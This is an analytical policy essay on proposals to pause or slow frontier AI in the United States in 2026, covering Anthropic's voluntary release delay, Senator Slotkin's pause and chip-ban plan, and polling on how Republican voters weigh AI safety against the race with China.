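Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait before any law required it. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during those two weeks. The company might lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and its methods for controlling models. It moved more than 100 technical staff towards safety work and stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei called these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, and that no particular incident had prompted the training delay.

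By Amodei's own estimate, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A six-week delay by all of them would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead. Only Anthropic delayed, and the effect on the American lead is much smaller because that lead depends on the best American model, whoever makes it, and OpenAI and Google could carry on. Anthropic mostly risked its own place among American companies. Investors don't seem to have minded, since its shares rose about 8% in early trading that day.

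This helps to explain why Sacks and Johnson advised companies in September to slow down on their own if they wanted to. One company can do so without much harm to the nation. But the same fact limits what its caution can achieve, because the other developers may build the dangerous system instead.

Some critics thought the 14 days almost useless. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI might escape human control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay this by 84 days, even if no progress took place during the waits. The legal waiting period would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless his competitors have to do so too. He thinks that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take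 any chance to delay it.

Häggström's position is known as SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and in November it set off a dispute among people who all feared superintelligence. Scott Alexander, who had defended the 2025 statement, argued against SURA, and the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) and Vitalik Buterin criticised his argument. The dispute resembles the one between hawks and pause campaigners, with OpenAI in the place of China. If one company stops while the rest continue, the world may be no safer and will have lost whatever influence the careful company had. But a company's example is more likely to sway the public and legislators than an American pause is to sway the Chinese Communist Party, so SURA is easier to defend for Anthropic than for the United States.

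### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

In the November essay Amodei gives three reasons for calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. Only the first reason involves China, and a pause that China verifiably joined would largely remove it. The benefits would still count against a multilateral pause, because it would delay new medicines for everyone. His belief that safe development is possible matters most, because he says Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded otherwise.

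None of these reasons shows that a pause is infeasible. A government that finds a pause undesirable might still be able to impose one on its own companies. Imposing one on China would depend on inspections and diplomacy.

Amodei's own fifth principle is a conditional pause, since it would require a company to stop training if its safety measures fell short. The United States would adopt it without a matching promise from Beijing. Anthropic's delay until January is a short pause by one company. The pause Amodei rejects is a general halt that would apply no matter how safe a developer's models were.

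Amodei's brief answer to the China objection, as Mowshowitz summarised it, was that the United States had other ways of holding China back, had to weigh the fear of China against the need for safety, and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei supported three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He had made the same argument in early 2025, but had then imagined using up six months of a two-year lead. Now he was asking Congress to start using up a lead of perhaps six to 12 months, and several public estimates were lower.

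A hawk would have some reason to accept the chip bills but refuse the speed limit, because a law that slows America down takes effect at once, while the benefits of tighter chip controls come later and depend on enforcement. Amodei has to reply that the danger from recursive self-improvement is urgent too.

### Slotkin's pause and chip ban

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, went further in an interview with TIME on Sunday 6 December. She called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China, and presented the plan as a matter of national security. Popli (2026) reported the interview the next day in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*. Jensen Huang had testified to Congress about competition with China a few days before the interview.

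In a Senate speech after the midterms, Sanders had again urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He granted that the experts' fears might be misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry", Giella reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. Hawks apply the same reasoning to the risk of Chinese domination. Slotkin's plan at least tries to guard against both dangers.

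Slotkin (2026) also wants a bipartisan joint committee of the House and Senate on AI, with "full power to pass laws" and oversee the industry, though a committee can only draft laws for the full House and Senate to pass. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946. That committee gave Congress expert members who could supervise a secret and dangerous technology. But the United States went on building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union tested its first one in 1949, so the precedent supports her case for oversight much better than her case for a halt.

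### Does a chip ban answer the China objection?

The chip ban partly answers the hawks' fear that China will catch up while America pauses, because China will catch up more slowly with fewer chips. Slotkin's plan resembles Steve Bannon's idea of quarantining China's AI industry before regulating at home, but Bannon would also stop smuggling and the theft of American technology. A ban on sales alone leaves Chinese companies with the chips they already own, smuggle in or rent abroad, and with those Huawei makes. It slows them only to the extent that they now depend on legal purchases from America.

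Timing is a further problem, because the pause would stop American training at once, while a ban on new chip sales would take months to slow Chinese developers. Suppose that America is seven months ahead, that copying plays no part in Chinese progress, and that the ban eventually halves China's speed. If China's speed halves on the first day of the pause, it needs 14 months to catch up. If Chinese developers keep their full speed for the first six months, they need only eight, because they close six months of the gap in that time and the last month in the next two. Washington could avoid most of this loss by banning the sales six months before the pause began, but Slotkin wants both immediately.

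Her halt to new data centres would set the United States back further, because American computing power would stop growing while China kept building. But companies that can't train better models need fewer new data centres, so much of the extra capacity would have had no use in frontier training during the pause. It could still have served ordinary users, or given the Americans a faster start when the pause ended.

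In November, David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who founded the campaign group Evitable, argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026) that AI can be stopped, but only with measures that target chips. Governments can count chips, and limits on them could bind developers in both countries, whereas a halt to data center construction in Michigan or Texas would affect only the American side.

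A chip ban does not address the other half of the China objection, that China would not stop. Slotkin's plan, as TIME reported it, does not make the American pause depend on a Chinese one. It is unilateral restraint with some protection, and would provide months of delay but no settlement. If the pause lasted long enough, the United States would have to resume training, persuade Beijing to join the pause, or let China take the lead.

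The chip ban might make Beijing harder to persuade. Amodei had also paired a slowdown with chip controls, and Stan reported that China's commerce ministry joined the attack on his September essay. To Beijing, a pause combined with a chip ban can look like an attempt to freeze the race while America is ahead. But the ban would also let Washington offer to resume some sales once inspectors confirmed that Chinese developers had stopped training. Many hawks would dislike that bargain because they want to keep the chip controls permanently.

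Slotkin complained to TIME that Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing". That is unlikely to win many of them over, but some already support parts of her plan. Security hawks want to stop the chip sales. Josh Hawley has called for a national moratorium on data centres and introduced a bill to ban exports of AI technology to China, though he would also have to support a pause on the models to join her.

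## What voters say when a pause is weighed against China

Republican voters are more cautious about AI than most of their party's officeholders. When pollsters ask them to choose between safety rules and speed, most choose the rules, even when the question mentions China. Far fewer want to stop development when mandatory safety measures are the alternative. The polls that mention China mostly ask about rules in general, so they are only an indirect guide to what voters would think of a pause like the one Elissa Slotkin proposed in December 2026.

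### The poll released with the October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute published *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) three days before its call to prohibit superintelligence. It reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, which the firm Bryson Gillette conducted online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. In the poll, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Slow, heavily regulated development was supported by 73% and opposed by 12%, while only 5% wanted advanced AI "as quickly as possible". On a separate question, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

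The first 64% combines two groups. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) shows that 30% of adults thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI, which leaves about 34% who would allow it once it was safe. The statement is closer to the second view, since it lets governments lift the ban.

According to Hardin, Max Tegmark said at the launch that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was counting everyone who had not picked the fastest option, including people who were unsure and the roughly 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. The 64% is a fairer measure of opposition.

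The poll listed "competing with other countries" among the possible benefits of superhuman AI, but it did not ask anyone to weigh safety against China. In the poll, 59% of adults called competition a good reason to develop superhuman AI and 64% wanted to wait or never build it, so at least 23% held both views. Republicans made up 47% of the 16% who favoured normal or fast development. If about a third of the sample was Republican, fewer than a quarter of Republicans favoured that pace.

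### Safety or the lead over China

In a 2025 survey with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, Gallup asked more directly whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. The question did not mention China or any other rival. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules, compared with 88% of Democrats. The sponsor works to strengthen American competitiveness, so it had no obvious interest in this result.

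*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll from December 2025 that asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages risks to the United States and rapid advancement "to stay ahead of countries like China". About eight in ten chose the careful approach. A Democratic and a Republican firm ran the poll together, which makes a partisan slant less likely. The wording still somewhat favored caution, because it didn't mention that the United States might fall behind if it was careful.

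In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority did, and that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm had asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. Most voters in that survey also wanted America to keep its lead and to slow China's AI development.

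Two polls in 2026 gave exact figures for Republicans. One, *AI Toplines* (2026), came from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution. Respondents chose between reviewing advanced models for serious risks before release and helping American companies develop AI quickly, and the question mentioned leaders who wanted to "stay ahead of foreign competitors". The other, *Trump and AI*, is a one-page set of results with no named sponsor. Respondents were asked in mid-September, just after Trump had rejected a slowdown, whether they put safety or innovation first.

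| Poll | Sample | Cautious choice / fast choice | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep safety rules even if slower / develop as quickly as possible | 80% / 9% | 79% for the rules |
| Balara, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful approach / rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% / 20% | Majority for care |
| Swartz, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules even if China may take the lead / no such rules | Majority for the rules | More for than against |
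| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Review before release / help companies develop quickly | 69% / 19% | 62% / 23% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety / innovation | 76% / 12% | 73% / 18% |

The China objection persuades some people. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling effort, asked voters in an older survey whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. It then raised the threat of China leading the world in AI and asked again. Support for speed rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits. This is weaker evidence than an experiment that shows the argument to a random half of the sample, because people who are asked the same question again after a one-sided argument may guess which answer the pollster hopes for, or stick to their first answer to seem consistent.

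Voters may also see the race differently from the people arguing about it in Washington. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), only 17% of Republicans and 9% of Democrats said the United States was ahead of China in AI, and larger shares of both parties said China was ahead. Most technical estimates put the United States ahead by several months. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may see little to lose in a pause, or may want the United States to catch up first. A question about giving up "America's lead" doesn't distinguish between these two views.

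### A ban, guardrails or nothing

Support for a halt depends heavily on which alternative pollsters offer. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked one group of voters to compare three policies, two at a time. The "ban", which is close to what campaigners call a pause, would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe. "Guardrails" would require companies to take safety and security measures. Under "no regulation", only people who used AI illegally would be responsible.

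| Choice | All | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% | 56% / 24% |
| Guardrails / no regulation | 78% / 8% | 77% / 9% |
| Ban / guardrails | 21% / 66% | 18% / 69% |

Campaigners and hawks could both cite these results truthfully, because the share of Republicans who preferred a ban was 56% on one question and less than one in five on another. The last row is the better guide to what they want from Congress, because it includes guardrails as a real option. The sample included only about 340 Republicans, so the margin of error for them is around seven points. A true majority may therefore not have preferred a ban, but the preference for guardrails over a ban is too large for that margin to put in doubt.

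None of these questions mentioned China. Voters who were told that Chinese developers would continue might switch from the ban to guardrails, but most already preferred guardrails.

An older AI Impacts comparison of polls shows a similar effect. When the pollster Public First offered the current pace as an option, 39% chose it and 33% wanted to slow down. Data for Progress gave people one argument for slowing and one against, and 56% agreed with the argument for slowing.

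Sponsors can also influence the results by choosing what to ask. TechNet (2025), an industry group, polled 1,978 registered voters that November and reported that 69% thought a single national standard was important so that AI start-ups could compete with bigger companies. That supports the industry's case against differing state laws, but a national standard could be strict or lax. The AI Policy Institute's questions are more likely to draw support for restrictions. In one, 83% of Republicans agreed that companies should hold off building systems smarter than humans until they can show they can control them, but the question didn't mention any downside to waiting.

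### Would Republicans prefer a pause that China joined?

A mutual pause should be easier to support than a unilateral one. Republicans have been fairly open to international agreements on AI, though less so in a poll that mentioned China. In a poll by the Program for Public Consultation (2026), 78% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats favoured working with other countries on a treaty to regulate large-scale AI. When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards and included the opponents' argument that China would keep developing AI without restrictions, Republicans favoured the standards by only 49% to 33%.

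The argument about China may explain part of the difference, but not necessarily all of it. In the institute's poll, 18% of Republicans were unsure, an answer almost nobody gave to the treaty question. The polls also had different samples and asked about different kinds of agreement.

Neither kind of agreement is the same as a pause that binds China. Many voters would doubt that Beijing would keep its word. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. None of these polls compared support for an American pause, a pause that China had promised to join, and one that inspectors could verify in both countries. Pollsters could usefully test this by putting each version to a different random group. If Republican support were higher only for the third, the problem would be distrust of China rather than dislike of a pause.

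There isn't much evidence on jobs either. In a late September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But people rated each goal separately, so someone could call both a high priority. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 61% called mass unemployment a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, and 64% said the same about systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways. Mentioning jobs may help campaigners reach people who don't fear superintelligence, but these figures don't suggest that it would greatly raise support for a pause.

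### After the September slowdown call

Most Republicans still said AI was developing too quickly after Trump rejected a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats held this view in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken on 24–28 September. YouGov had found 56% and 68% in July. The Republican figure hardly changed, although a comparison between two pollsters can't rule out a small shift.

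Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those surveyed, 47% chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Most people who wanted a change of pace therefore preferred something closer to Dario Amodei's proposal than to a halt. A much larger share, 86%, favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed it.

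Other pollsters found similar majorities. In a survey that Rasmussen Reports funded itself, 64% of likely voters supported government regulation, up from 61% in March (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) found that most voters wanted new regulations. Just before the midterms, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence.

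### Does it decide their vote?

In another September survey, 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). Poll respondents can state this preference without weighing it against other issues, but in an election, a Republican who wants guardrails may have to choose between a Democrat who promises them and a Republican who agrees with him about taxes, abortion and immigration.

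Voters also weren't sure which party would handle AI better. In the Quinnipiac poll, they favoured the Democrats by 42% to 29%, but two weeks earlier Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party.

The *Trump and AI* results suggest that most Republicans don't hold President Trump's handling of AI against him. Only 40% of them approved of it and 42% were unsure, but 77% approved of his performance overall. And 28% thought he put safety ahead of innovation, so some may have disagreed with his position without knowing it.

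### Republican voters and Republican officeholders

The widest gap between Republican voters and their leaders is over mandatory testing. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, Republicans favored mandatory government review of advanced models over voluntary review, 62% to 24%. That puts them closer to Josh Hawley than to Ted Cruz or Mike Johnson.

Some of this support may depend on who is in power. The institute also asked about government safety tests, telling respondents that the federal government was already running them with AI companies and that critics said they could slow American development. Republicans supported the tests by 65% to 18%, a larger margin than among Democrats. They may have trusted the testers more because Trump was in office. Their support could fall if he campaigned against testing or a Democratic president took charge of it.

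Republican voters agree with the security hawks on chips. They supported restrictions on sharing AI hardware and software with China and other adversaries by 72% to 13%, even after reading that the limits might hurt American companies. Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200s to China is harder to reconcile with that majority's view than anything Jim Banks has proposed. But the voters are much closer to their leaders on a halt. No Republican in Congress joined Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar when they announced their bill to ban superintelligence, and only 18% of Republican voters preferred the institute's ban to guardrails.
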